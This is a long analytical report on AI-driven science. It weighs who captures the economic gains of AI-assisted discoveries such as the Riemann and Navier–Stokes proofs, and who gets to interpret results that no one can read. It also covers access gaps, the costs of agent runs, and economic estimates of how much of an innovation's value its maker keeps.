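# AI-Driven Science: Who Captures the Gains and Who Interprets the Results

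## What are the two worries, and where do they come from?

AI-driven science is research in which an AI system does a substantial part of finding, proving or testing a result. A recent example is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed among the whole numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof found with the help of its model Claude. Ball (2026) reports in *A New Age of Mathematics Has Arrived* that the proof takes up 250,000 pages and 17 million lines of computer code. Nobody can read it in any ordinary sense, but a proof-checking program called Lean has passed it. Mathematicians outside Anthropic therefore have a machine-checked proof, but they still have to work out why the hypothesis holds and what else follows from it.

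Announcements like this one prompt two worries. The worry about distribution is that a few firms and their sponsors will get most of the money and credit from AI-driven science, and will choose which problems the strongest systems work on. The worry about interpretation is that a few people will decide what the results mean, because nobody else can question the systems or follow their work. Writers often treat the two worries as one. *Beyond Navier–Stokes* (Bowne-Anderson, 2026), an essay on AI's recent results in mathematics, lists both "human understanding" and "corporate power" in its introductory line.

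Either worry can come true without the other. A company could use a secret model to design a drug, patent it and keep most of the profit, while any pharmacologist could read the patent and see how the drug works. Or a company could publish a theorem that anyone may use for free, with a proof that only its own staff can explain. Both worries arise because a small number of organisations have the strongest models. The Riemann proof came from an AI company, and Ball notes that a month earlier researchers at OpenAI had announced an AI-assisted proof of a weaker form of the hypothesis. James Maynard of Oxford ranked that weaker result above anything else in analytic number theory in the past century.

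In this report, checking a result means establishing that it is correct, and interpreting it means explaining why it holds, what it implies and what people should do about it. Adding up the items on an electricity bill is checking, and a pocket calculator is enough for that. The calculator can't help with interpretation, such as working out that the bill doubled because the freezer door no longer shuts and that a new seal would pay for itself by spring.

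On the money side, the captured share of a discovery is the fraction of its total value to society that the discoverer keeps as profit. Spillover is the value that goes to everyone else. Suppose a gardener breeds a tomato worth £1,000 in total to the people on one street, and keeps £50 of that as profit from selling seedlings. The captured share is 5% and the spillover is £950.

An internal model is one that its developer uses but has not released to the public. The access gap is the difference between what a developer's own staff and partners can run and what outside researchers can run. This gap matters to both worries because insiders can pursue the next discovery first and can also ask further questions of the system that made the last one.

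### Knowing without understanding

The worry about interpretation is older than language models. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that regions sharing a border differ. The proof relied on 1,200 hours of computer time. A mathematician writing in Boston Review in June 2026 recalls that no one seriously doubted the arguments behind the calculations. The objection was that a proof ought to leave its reader with some understanding, which Frank Bonsall thought impossible "if part of the argument is hidden away in a box". Thomas Hales and colleagues later spent eleven years turning another computer-assisted proof, about the densest way to stack spheres, into a form that a machine could check line by line. That settled whether the proof was correct, but nobody claimed that it had improved anyone's understanding.

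People outside mathematics live with this all the time. Doctors have prescribed the diabetes drug metformin for decades without fully knowing how it works, and chess grandmasters study computer moves that they cannot entirely explain. Carter uses both examples in *The Legibility Problem* (2026), but thinks AI will make the situation different in kind. Metformin came out of a long chain of human experiments, from herbal medicine through animal studies to clinical trials, whereas there is no particular reason to expect an AI system to work in concepts that people already have. Carter's main fear is that useful discoveries will be stranded in a mass of output that no laboratory or regulator can parse, and he proposes building a "translation layer" between AI research and human research.

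Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Daniel Huttenlocher, a dean at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), turned this into a political argument in *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution*, published in The Wall Street Journal in February 2023. Since the Enlightenment, they argue, science has earned trust by building knowledge step by step, with each step "testable and teachable", so that people came to understand new things as they learned them. A system like ChatGPT gives the answer first, distilled from more text than any person could hold, and neither its users nor its makers can trace how it got there. Their central claim is therefore that highly complex AI "furthers human knowledge but not human understanding".

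The political concerns come from people's deference to AI and the cost of building it. People already over-trust automated systems (automation bias), and the three expect fluent, authoritative-sounding text to make this worse. They warn that whole groups may come to obey an authority whose reasoning they mostly cannot examine, and compare this with the hold ideologies had on populations in the 20th century. They also estimate that training each of the biggest models costs over $1 billion, which few organisations can pay, even if thousands of businesses can afford a subscription. Leadership is therefore likely to pass to the people and institutions that control access to a limited number of machines, meaning a small group within each society and a few superpowers among states. But they predict that after a transitional stage, older models will become cheaper and power may begin to spread out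 again.

This is a forecast with little evidence behind it. The three tried a handful of questions on ChatGPT. When they asked for six references on Kissinger's thoughts about technology, they got one real title with the wrong date, and the rest were convincing inventions. This shows that the model made things up, which is a different problem from being right for reasons nobody can follow. The contrast with Enlightenment science also looks too sharp, given metformin. The Riemann proof separates the two words that they put together, since a program has tested every step of it but so far nobody can teach it. Their forecast that power will spread is also doubtful, because cheap access to last year's model may not help anyone question the output of this year's.

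Kissinger and Schmidt returned to the theme in *Genesis*, a 2024 book written with the technology consultant Craig Mundie. Publishers Weekly called the book "warmed-over" and quoted its warning that AI might bring back "a premodern acceptance of unexplained authority".

### Scientists as interpreters

Ted Chiang had already imagined this situation in a short story. According to Black Gate's *Birthday Reviews*, it appeared in Nature on 1 June 2000 as "Catching Crumbs from the Table", and Chiang renamed it "The Evolution of Human Science" for a 2002 collection. In the story, superintelligent "metahumans" do science that ordinary people cannot follow, and human scientists no longer do original research. Instead they practise what Chiang calls hermeneutics, a term for interpreting texts, especially scripture. They take metahuman devices apart to see how they work, and they watch metahuman experiments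 and try to explain their purpose. *Science as Hermeneutics*, a 2020 post on the science blog 4 gravitons, calls the picture "oddly familiar". *Scientists and Their Discoveries*, Herche and Kern's study of Chiang's fiction, opens with his question of what human scientists are for once the frontier of inquiry has "moved beyond the comprehension of humans".

Some mathematicians now expect roughly this for themselves. Mark Kisin of Harvard compares the future of the field to an English department, where most of the staff critique literature rather than write it. Mathematicians might study AI proofs closely and teach them in seminars. Cepelewicz also quotes Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto in *Mathematics may shift to more closely resemble the humanities because of AI*. Litt expects research mathematics as people practise it today to end, but he thinks there will still be mathematicians.

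None of this involves a monopoly. The ordinary humans in Chiang's story are all on the same side of the gap, and no company owns the metahumans. In Kisin's seminar, any critic can examine the proof and disagree with the teacher. Interpreting the work of a superior mind may be a comedown for a scientist, but it gives nobody power over anybody else unless some interpreters have an advantage that the rest cannot match.

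### The word "priesthood"

Critics of computing called such a group a priesthood long before the present worry about AI. TIME's April 1965 cover story, *The Cybernated Generation*, used the comparison only to describe how white-shirted attendants looked as they moved among the machines "like priests serving in a shrine". Ted Nelson used it as an accusation in 1974 in *Computer Lib / Dream Machines*, a self-published book meant to teach computing to everyone. Under the heading "The Computer Priesthood", he complained that experts hoard knowledge because knowledge is power. He thought this gave computer people a stranglehold on every large organisation, and mentioned members of Congress who could not get information out of government computers. He did not think programmers were unusually bad, and guessed that librarians would have hoarded the machines just as much.

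John Backus, who led the IBM team behind the programming language FORTRAN, gave the fullest insider account. In his conference talk *Programming in America in the 1950s*, Backus (1976) said that many programmers had come to see themselves as "a priesthood guarding skills and mysteries far too complex for ordinary mortals". They welcomed small aids that reduced their own drudgery, but responded with hostility and derision to any plan to let outsiders program. His main example is a system that J. Halcombe Laning and Neal Zierler had running at MIT by January 1954, which let users write ordinary algebra and translated it into machine instructions. The field almost entirely ignored it. Backus also reports one legitimate reason, which was that programs written this way ran about ten times slower. FORTRAN took three years to build and produced programs that could compete with hand-written ones,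 but most programmers scorned it until it was nearly finished.

Backus calls these recollections "definitely biased", and he had his own system to defend. But a 1954 paper he quotes supports his account, describing professional users who felt that instructing a machine "could not be turned over to the uninitiated". The priesthood in his story also lost, when FORTRAN, a translating program, let far more people write for the machine directly. This brings to mind Carter's translation layer, though FORTRAN translated from people to machines and Carter needs the reverse.

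Writers who applied the word to AI and data did not always make the same complaint. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier used it to complain about distribution. In *The Myth Of AI* (2014), Lanier compared AI to a religion in which people believe they are serving a deity but in fact support "an elite class that was the priesthood for that deity". Lanier cited machine translation, which relied on examples from millions of human translators who were not paid for them, while the money went to whoever ran the computers. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil came closer to the interpretation worry in The Saturday Evening Post's *The Math Whizzes Who Nearly Brought Down Wall Street* (2017). O'Neil described mathematical models whose workings were invisible to all but "the highest priests in their domain", and whose verdicts no one could dispute, even when they did harm.

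It is unclear who first used the word "priests" for people who interpret AI's discoveries, as opposed to running the machines or profiting from them. Physics World reports one clear use, by a speaker named He at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, a meeting of prize-winning and young mathematicians and computer scientists. The speaker strongly wanted to see the Riemann hypothesis proved, and was willing to see human mathematicians "become priests to oracles" if a proof required it.

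In the comparison with clergy, a community believes that a text should govern what it does, but only the clergy can read the language. Everyone else has to take their word for what the text says, and a layman who suspects a self-serving reading cannot show it. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher have this history in mind when they bring up the Gutenberg Bible. Printing let scholars share and replicate findings, which gradually undermined a faith-based interpretation of the world. The three writers think AI partly reverses this process.

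The comparison fits a case like the Riemann proof. Anyone who publishes a ten-page summary of the proof will have readers who cannot check the summary against the original. If those readers accept it anyway, the writer has what might be called interpretive power, the ability to convince people who cannot test what they are told.

The comparison with medieval clergy may not fit, because the clergy could read the manuscript. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". *The Black Box Myth*, published by Tech Policy Press, quotes this line and notes that he meant the inner workings of the network. A company could be ignorant of those and still explain what its model produced, and Carter treats the two as separate problems. But if humans cannot read a proof, Anthropic's staff cannot read it either. Their advantage, if they have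 one, is that they can question the system further, perhaps with a stronger model than anyone outside can use. A medieval villager who got hold of the manuscript would still have needed several years of Latin, but outsiders could make up much of the difference as soon as they had an equally good model.

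## Who can do research with the strongest AI, and who pays for it?

Outsiders can properly question an AI result only if they have a model about as good as the one that produced it. Producing new results also requires computing power to run the model, data for it to work on, people who know what to ask, and, in many fields, a laboratory. AI companies control some of these resources almost completely but have no special control over others.

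### What AI-driven science needs

Most scientists rent their computing power from whoever sells the model, and pay for each token, a fragment of a word, that the model reads or writes. First Proof, a non-profit project run by mathematicians, tests how well AI systems do research mathematics. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of four systems on ten problems. The servers that sent out the questions cost less than $35, while the charges for the models came to roughly $9,100. A university can therefore take part without owning special hardware, but it doesn't set the price or control the machines that do nearly all the computing.

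Companies build almost all of the strongest AI models. Nur Ahmed and colleagues reported in 2023 that industry's share of the largest AI models had risen from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. First Proof's October 2026 trial is too small to update that percentage, but it is consistent with it. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists five systems, all of which ran on companies' models. An academic team built one of them, ProofCouncil, but it used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to do the mathematics. ProofCouncil is a harness, meaning software that breaks a problem into steps, calls a model many times and checks the work.

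Data is much easier to get, at least in mathematics and molecular biology. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave every AI they tested the same offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, points to a database of structures that Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted for more than 200 million proteins. But only the AI companies have the record of what scientists type into their models. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, note that academic work on AI's effect on science has mostly relied on publications, citations and patents, which arrive late and track adoption imperfectly.

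A self-driving laboratory chooses, carries out and analyses physical experiments without a person deciding each step. King traces the field to Eve, a robot that screened chemical compounds for drug discovery, and warns that machines able to do the whole of science could "concentrate scientific power". Codreanu and colleagues find that AI currently speeds up computational work and moves the bottleneck to physical experiments and validation. If experiments are the bottleneck, laboratory owners gain bargaining power. These are still mostly universities, hospitals and drug companies, though AI companies are starting to move in. Hammersley (2026), in *Frontier models, transparency and trust; a new golden age in research…for some?*, mentions that Anthropic has announced a drug discovery programme for neglected diseases.

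Hammersley's main concern is staff. Levent Alpöge, who announced the Riemann proof, has a doctorate in mathematics and has worked at Anthropic since 2024. In July 2026 Alpöge used Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, another long-standing problem. Hammersley argues that people in such jobs have a significant advantage over everybody else, because they can use models their employer has not yet fully released. But universities still have most of the people who can judge the results. First Proof needed 30 expert referees to grade 39 AI solutions in its second trial. It also required the mathematicians who wrote the problems to promise not to work or consult for AI companies between March and September 2026, which suggests that offers of such work are not rare.

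### Who can run which model

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations shows how valuable an internal model can be. The equations describe how fluids flow, and whether they can "blow up" was one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that they can, though the credit is disputed. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that 10,000 AI agents found the proof using a model that was not available to the public. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the company called this model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", its flagship product at the time.

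First Proof's opening round in February 2026 gives a rough measure of the access gap. The organisers published ten lemmas, small results they had proved but not released, and gave everyone a week to prove them. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that OpenAI's system apparently proved five and Google DeepMind's six, about eight between them. The best public models had proved two in the organisers' own tests, and all the amateurs and professionals who tried to improve on that added one more. Nobody outside the two companies could check how they did it. They may have used better models or better harnesses, or had help from staff mathematicians, although Google's team said that no human had intervened. First Proof now runs every system itself and admits only publicly available models, which makes its results far more trustworthy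 but means they can no longer measure the gap.

Outsiders eventually get these models, sometimes quickly. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems in mathematics and computer science, which it had found with an internal version of Astra. Astra was on public sale by early September, little more than a month later, but by then OpenAI had used a stronger internal model on Navier–Stokes.

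Some models are available only to approved partners. OpenAI restricts its life-science model, GPT-Rosalind, to "qualified research organizations". Anthropic's general-purpose Claude Fable models block professional questions about biology and drug development because the answers could also help someone cause harm. Anthropic limits biologists and chemists on its research plans to its Opus models. It is working with the US government on a programme to give approved life scientists access to the more restricted Mythos models, and has enrolled the first participants. These safety rules widen the access gap in biology, and biologists can't get around them simply by paying more.

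Most other researchers can pay for a model or apply to use one free. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* says the company does not want the gains from its best models to be "concentrated in a few companies and well-resourced labs". OpenAI began offering free accounts to 10,000 researchers in summer 2026 and plans to reach 100,000 through 2027. Anthropic opened 10,000 places for one year, with a free standard plan and a $15-a-month plan that allows five times as much use. Researchers who need more for a project can apply to Anthropic for up to $50,000 in credits.

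These programmes are generous but don't reach everyone. OpenAI's applicants must work at selected universities with a high level of research activity, and applicants for Anthropic's free plan must lead a group at an academic or non-profit institution. An independent mathematician could get neither kind of account, but could still apply for Anthropic's project credits, which are open to any researcher. OpenAI's January usage report (OpenAI, 2026) cites a UNESCO estimate that about 0.1% of the world's people are scientists, which is roughly eight million. The full 100,000 accounts would cover only a little over 1% of them. When OpenAI's programme opened, the best model it offered was GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, while the company's own staff were solving open problems with Astra that same summer.

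Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run them, so no one controls access. In October, First Proof (2026) tested a system built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All of its submissions, which cost about $2,000 in total, contained major errors. The reviewers thought it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. That suggests a lag of ten months or more in research mathematics, compared with the four months or so that the research group Epoch AI measured across general benchmarks in May 2026. The evidence for the longer lag is thin because it comes from one model in one team's harness. First Proof plans to test open-weight systems separately in January 2027 to find out how they fail.

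### What 880,000 agent-hours cost

An agent is a copy of a model that works through a task by itself, using tools. OpenAI says its agents reached the Navier–Stokes proof about 88 hours after the first one started. If all 10,000 agents worked the whole time, they did 880,000 hours of work, which would take one agent about a century running day and night.

One way to price an agent-hour is to count tokens. OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes and about 300 billion on all the problems they attempted. The software developer Simon Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price for Astra. At the same price, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost $6.5 million, or about $7.40 per agent-hour.

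The other way is to look at what someone else pays for a fleet of agents. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes how Peter Steinberger, a programmer, ran up that bill with 100 coding agents. If they worked round the clock, each cost about $18 an hour. An optimised set-up would have cost $300,000 a month, or about $4 an hour each. If an ordinary three-year grant in pure mathematics is worth $300,000, it would pay for one month of the optimised set-up.

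| Price per agent-hour | Where the price comes from | 880,000 agent-hours | Equivalent in $300,000 grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | Steinberger's agents, optimised | $3.5 million | 12 |
| $7.40 | OpenAI's token count at Astra's public price | $6.5 million | 22 |
| $18 | Steinberger's agents, as billed | $15.8 million | 53 |

The $6.5 million estimate is probably the best of these, since it uses tokens that OpenAI counted in the run itself. It also fits the "millions of dollars" that OpenAI's executives gave reporters, according to Axios. It could still be too high or too low. It leaves out the cost of everything the agents read, and Willison points out that outsiders don't know the cost structure of the internal model. OpenAI also pays its own costs, not its list price. Anyone planning a similar project would do better to budget for the full $15 million, because nobody could have known beforehand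 which of the problems would be solved.

In First Proof's second trial, the four systems cost between $8 and $951 per problem, and seven of the ten problems got an acceptable proof from at least one system. ProofCouncil did best, with six acceptable solutions, and *ProofCouncil* (2026) puts its cost at about $350 per problem. GPT-5.5 Pro, asked once per problem, cost about $12 per problem and solved four of the nine on which it could be compared with ProofCouncil. By October the price had dropped. Astra answered seven of ten new problems correctly for $36 in total, and ProofCouncil, which used Astra among other models, answered nine for $1,888.

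The two extra problems therefore cost more than $900 each. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against drawing strong conclusions from such comparisons, because the two systems differed in their models, tools and number of attempts. It also warns against pooling the second and third trials into one success rate, because both the problems and the scoring changed.

One proof can cost $5 and another $6.5 million because the problems are so different. Mathematicians had already solved every First Proof problem, and in the second trial each problem had a proof of at most eight pages. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy spent four or five months on the research behind theirs, while another group needed only an afternoon. There was no assurance that the Navier–Stokes agents could find a proof. OpenAI had groups of agents try many different approaches, then shared the most useful ideas from each group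 with the others. Most of the money in a search like that goes to approaches that fail.

Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI models on 68 open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose ones whose solutions would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model had up to $300 and 72 hours per problem, and had to write its proof in Lean, the proof-checking language also used to verify the Riemann proof. Astra solved two problems (3%) and the other four models solved none, so Astra's cost was up to about $10,000 per solution. The mathematics alone may cost less, because a model can find a correct argument but reach the spending limit while translating it into Lean.

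Money is therefore hardly an obstacle for problems of First Proof's size, since any mathematics department can afford $36. But a department that relies on Astra depends on OpenAI to keep selling it at that price, and October's open-weight entrant was no substitute. Money matters a great deal for the largest problems. At $7.40 an hour per agent, Anthropic's maximum research credit of $50,000 would pay for 10,000 agents for about 40 minutes. After a trial in which the most expensive systems cost around $2,000, First Proof's organisers already report concerns that access to computing could become a barrier to basic research in mathematics.

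With OpenAI's ten results from August, the advantage came from having the model first. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's estimate that finding all ten solutions took about $2,000 worth of tokens. At $200 each, thousands of researchers could have afforded them, but they didn't have the model, and a larger grant would not have given them access. The estimate may understate the cost, since it covers the problems that Astra solved and perhaps not the ones it failed on. Adamczewski and Bloom criticize AI mathematics in general for this kind of omission, calling announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". But even if nine attempts in ten had failed, each solution would still have cost only about $2,000.

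### What scientists do with it

The companies have also published most of the evidence on how scientists use AI. The largest study, by Codreanu and colleagues, comes from Google and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, working with researchers at MIT. The study combined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, and a survey of over 600 scientists. Nearly half of the scientists said they used some form of AI every day. On average they reported saving almost seven hours a week, and most of that time went back into research.

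The scientists also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, a lot of time spent checking AI output, and a drift towards safer questions. The backlog matters for concentration because a group with its own robots and technicians can work through it, while a group with only a chatbot subscription gets a longer list of things it can't afford to test. The seven hours saved are the scientists' own estimate, and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

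OpenAI analysed scientific requests made to its products between 21 June and 20 July 2026, comparing the heaviest-using fifth of users in each field with the rest. Nearly 7% of the heavy users' requests were for tasks that would take a person four hours or more, against 3.5% for the others. OpenAI presents this as a sign that intensive use goes with more ambitious work, but researchers with ambitious projects probably also have more reason to use AI heavily, and the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations. The company also says that 1.3 million people a week use ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics, sending 8.4 million messages. It had published the same two figures in January, so they don't show whether use grew in between.

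The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds men use AI coding agents more* reports that social scientists' general use of AI was fairly even across career stages, genders and university ranks, but their use of coding agents was not. Researchers with typically male names used these agents more than twice as often as those with typically female names, even within the same discipline and career stage. Economists used them most, at 39%. If most of the gains come from agents, equal access to chatbots won't do much to spread the benefits more evenly.

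All three companies sell in the market they were studying, and Google and OpenAI relied on logs of their own products. None of them has much reason to look for scientists who tried AI and gave it up. Anthropic has partly addressed this with a pilot programme that let groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, choose their own questions and analyse about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The company believes this was the first time outsiders had run public independent studies on an AI company's usage data.

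### Who pays

AI companies are among the main funders of outside research with AI. OpenAI has committed more than $250 million through 2027. The total includes the free academic accounts, NextGenAI, a $50 million initiative for research institutions, and OpenAI's part in the Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy programme that brings frontier AI to national laboratories and universities. Some of this support is access to OpenAI's own products, which laboratories can't use to hire staff.

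First Proof has a more mixed set of backers. Its October trial was funded partly by DARPA, the US military's research agency, and by two philanthropic funds, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the AI for Math Fund. The charity Renaissance Philanthropy runs the AI for Math Fund with support from XTX Markets, a trading firm. Google's charitable arm also contributed, as did Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models were being tested.

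First Proof's organisers accept company money only as unrestricted donations and spend it on creating and grading the problems, including modest research funding for the referees. None of it pays the editors or directors. The referees also don't know which system wrote the proof they are grading. This should protect the scores, but First Proof still depends partly on the companies for the resources to test their systems.

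Money from other sources often ends up with the same companies. A team of fourteen at the University of California, Los Angeles, including the mathematician Terence Tao, submitted the most expensive entry in the second trial. Model fees for its ten problems came to $4,799, all for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. When a foundation or government agency pays for this kind of research, much of the grant goes to the company that sells the model.

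OpenAI's commitment also looks smaller per account. If all of the $200 million left after NextGenAI went to the 100,000 free accounts, each would get about $2,000 worth of use through 2027. That would pay for one ProofCouncil run on ten First Proof problems, or for 10,000 Navier–Stokes agents for a minute and a half.

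## Who captures the money from a discovery made with AI?

Suppose a chemist spends $36 on model fees, the cost of Astra's whole run in First Proof's October trial, and the answer leads to a much better battery. The battery could be worth billions of dollars to drivers and power companies, but OpenAI would receive only the $36. The worry about distribution assumes that AI companies will find a way to take a share of the billions.

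### What innovators have kept until now

Innovators have rarely kept much of the value they created. In his 2004 paper *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, the Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American business outside farming kept about 2.2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Customers got nearly all the rest, through lower prices and better products.

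Nordhaus modelled a firm that finds a cheaper way to make something, and used national figures on productivity and profits to estimate how much of the saving such firms keep. By his estimate, an innovator starts with about 7% of the innovation's yearly value. He judged that this share shrinks by about 20% a year as rivals copy the idea or find something better. At those rates, an innovation worth $100 million a year would earn its maker $7 million in the first year and less than $1 million in the tenth.

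A simplified version of the model fits on one line:

captured share = a × r ÷ (r + d)

Here *a* is the share the innovator keeps at the start, *d* is the rate at which that share shrinks each year, and *r* is the discount rate, or how much less money is worth for each year it is delayed. With *a* at 7% and *d* at 20%, a discount rate of about 9% gives Nordhaus's 2.2%. An innovator can therefore capture a larger share overall by taking more at the start or by holding on to it for longer.

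The estimate has several weaknesses. It covers everything that made the economy more productive, including university research and tricks that workers picked up on the job, which no firm could have charged for. If only half the gains came from firms' own innovations, firms kept 4.4% of that half. The average also hides large differences between innovations, since a patented drug earns its owner far more than a better way of stacking shelves. The data stop in 2001, before Google and the smartphone makers earned most of their profits. But official statistics tend to miss improvements in product quality and health, and if the true gains were larger than measured, innovators kept an even smaller share.

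*Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005), a follow-up with estimates for separate industries, counts as profit only what a firm earns above the normal return on investment and risk. A firm that keeps 2.2% has therefore already covered its costs and paid its investors the going rate.

Research spending is so productive that capturing even a small share of the gains can be worthwhile. In *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, Jones and Summers (2022) imagine that a country stops all research for one year, then resumes as before. It saves a year's research budget but reaches every later level of income a year late. In the United States, research and development costs about 2.7% of national income and productivity grows about 1.8% a year, so the pause would leave income about 1.8% lower in every future year. At a discount rate of 5%, that loss is worth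 36% of one year's income today. Dividing 36 by 2.7 gives a return to society of $13.30 for each dollar spent.

That figure is calculated as if research paid off at once and caused all productivity growth. With an average delay of ten years, Jones and Summers get $8.10 per dollar. If new ideas must be built into machines before they are useful, and the cost of those machines is included, the return falls to between $4 and $5.30. These are all averages, so they don't show what one more dollar would bring. They do include failed projects, which case studies of famous inventions leave out.

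An innovator who captures Nordhaus's 2.2% makes about 29 cents of extra profit from $13.30 of social value. The comparison is rough because Jones and Summers include government research, but it explains how innovation can earn a firm ordinary returns while everyone else gains far more.

The alchemist fallacy in the title of Nordhaus's 2005 paper is the belief that someone who learned to make gold would become rich, when gold would instead become cheap. Nordhaus thought that buyers of internet shares in the 1990s had made this mistake. They correctly expected computers to transform the economy but overestimated how much of the benefit the companies would keep. High valuations for AI companies are therefore weak evidence that the companies will capture much of the value of science.

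### One firm's share of everything

A simple formula shows what would have to change:

firm's share of all gains = fraction of discoveries it takes part in × its captured share of each

If all discoveries were equally valuable and a company's models had a part in 60% of them, keeping 2.2% of the value of each of those would give the company about 1.3% of all gains. Keeping 20% would give it 12%. Nobody has measured what share of the value companies keep in AI-driven science, and the 20% is only an illustration.

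Even 1.3% would be a lot of money. In an economy of $30 trillion, roughly that of the United States, one year of productivity growth is worth about $10.8 trillion by Jones and Summers's method. A company that captured 1.3% of that would make $143 billion in extra profit from a single year's discoveries. One that captured 12% would make $1.3 trillion, enough to outspend most governments.

Taking part in more discoveries wouldn't get a company from one to the other. With the captured share at 2.2%, the company's own share would rise only from 1.3% to 2.2% even if its models contributed to every discovery on Earth. The captured share has much more room to grow, so the worry about money depends mostly on whether AI raises it. The simplified version of Nordhaus's model, again with a discount rate of 9%, gives an idea of how hard it would be to raise that share.

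| Share kept at the start | Yearly shrinkage | Captured share | Firm's share of all gains, at 60% of discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 20% | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| 7% | none | 7% | 4.2% |
| 31% | 5% | 20% | 12% |
| 64% | 20% | 20% | 12% |

A company that kept every method secret forever, but had no more bargaining power than past innovators, would get only 7% of the value. To reach 20%, it would also have to take a much larger share at the start. This is even harder for a company that only sells access to its model, because the customer makes the discovery and wants the profit too.

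### Competition between model makers

An AI company can demand a larger share of the money when its customer can't go elsewhere. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) found fierce competition. Its first draft, from September 2023, had described a market led by one model, OpenAI's GPT-4. Fourteen months later, 16 laboratories had models better than the original GPT-4, and OpenAI had cut its price per unit of output by 92%. Many observers thought the leading companies were barely covering the cost of running their models. Korinek and Vipra compare this to Bertrand competition, in which firms selling near-identical products undercut each other until the price is close to the cost of serving one more customer.

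Prices have kept falling since then. According to the OECD's June 2026 brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*, the quality-adjusted price of language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, while the number of developers rose from 9 to 47. The number of developers offering the best quality available at some price rose from two to eight in three years, and few models remained the best at their price for more than a few months.

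However, Korinek and Vipra worry that this competition won't last. Large firms have an advantage because training a frontier model is expensive, while running it costs little and the same model can do many jobs. As training costs rise, a market of a given size can support fewer firms. The market is growing too, and they leave open whether it will grow faster than the costs. Early digital platforms also went through years of losses and heavy competition before one or two survivors began to earn monopoly profits.

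The comparison with platforms is imperfect. People join a social network because their friends are on it, but a chemist gains little from other chemists using the same model. Korinek and Vipra accept this, but point to an advantage that platforms lacked: an AI laboratory with a better internal model can use it to build the next model faster. If progress doesn't get harder too quickly, the leader could pull further ahead until customers had no real alternative.

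The evidence so far suggests that no company leads for long. OpenAI and Anthropic announced their results on the Riemann hypothesis only a month apart. In Nordhaus's terms, a lead of a few months means that the profits from an innovation shrink very fast. But the OECD's price figures cover only models that companies sell, and a company could sell last season's model at cost while using a newer, internal one to make its own discoveries.

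Some companies also own businesses that could use those discoveries. Korinek and Vipra describe how model makers have merged with, or signed exclusive contracts with, suppliers and customers. They also cite an early case of unequal access, in which OpenAI let the language-learning company Duolingo, the payments company Stripe and the bank Morgan Stanley use GPT-4 before their competitors could. In drug discovery, a few months of exclusive access to a model might be enough to file the first patent on a family of molecules. A model maker could charge much more than its usual price per token for that head start.

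Model makers also have suppliers who can charge them a lot. Nvidia had about 90% of the market for graphics chips in 2023, according to a figure the OECD cites, and three companies had 74% of the cloud market. The brief adds that agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots do, so a scientist's bill can rise even as the price of each token falls. Much of that extra revenue may go to the owners of chips and data centres, which are other companies when the model maker rents its computers.

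### Who owns the scarce step

The bill for AI tokens is a small part of the cost of a new medicine. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in a chapter also called *AI in Science*, divide research into four stages: choosing a question, having an idea, designing something to try, and testing it. AI has helped most with design, for example by proposing molecules, while testing may remain the bottleneck for a long time.

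The chapter cites work by the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti on "weak links". When a job needs several kinds of work, the slowest kind limits total output. Mental work makes up about a third of the economy. If machines did all of it instantly and for free, the other two-thirds would take as long as before, so output would rise by only half. In Jones and Tonetti's model, which allows for gradual automation, output is 4% above its previous path after 20 years and 19% above it after 40.

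These growth figures also matter for who gets paid, because an abundant good earns its owner little. Suppose a hospital network can run ten trials a year. If drug companies bring it ten promising molecules, it has little room to bargain. If AI systems produce a thousand, the molecules' owners have to compete for the ten places, and the hospitals can ask for higher fees or part of the profit.

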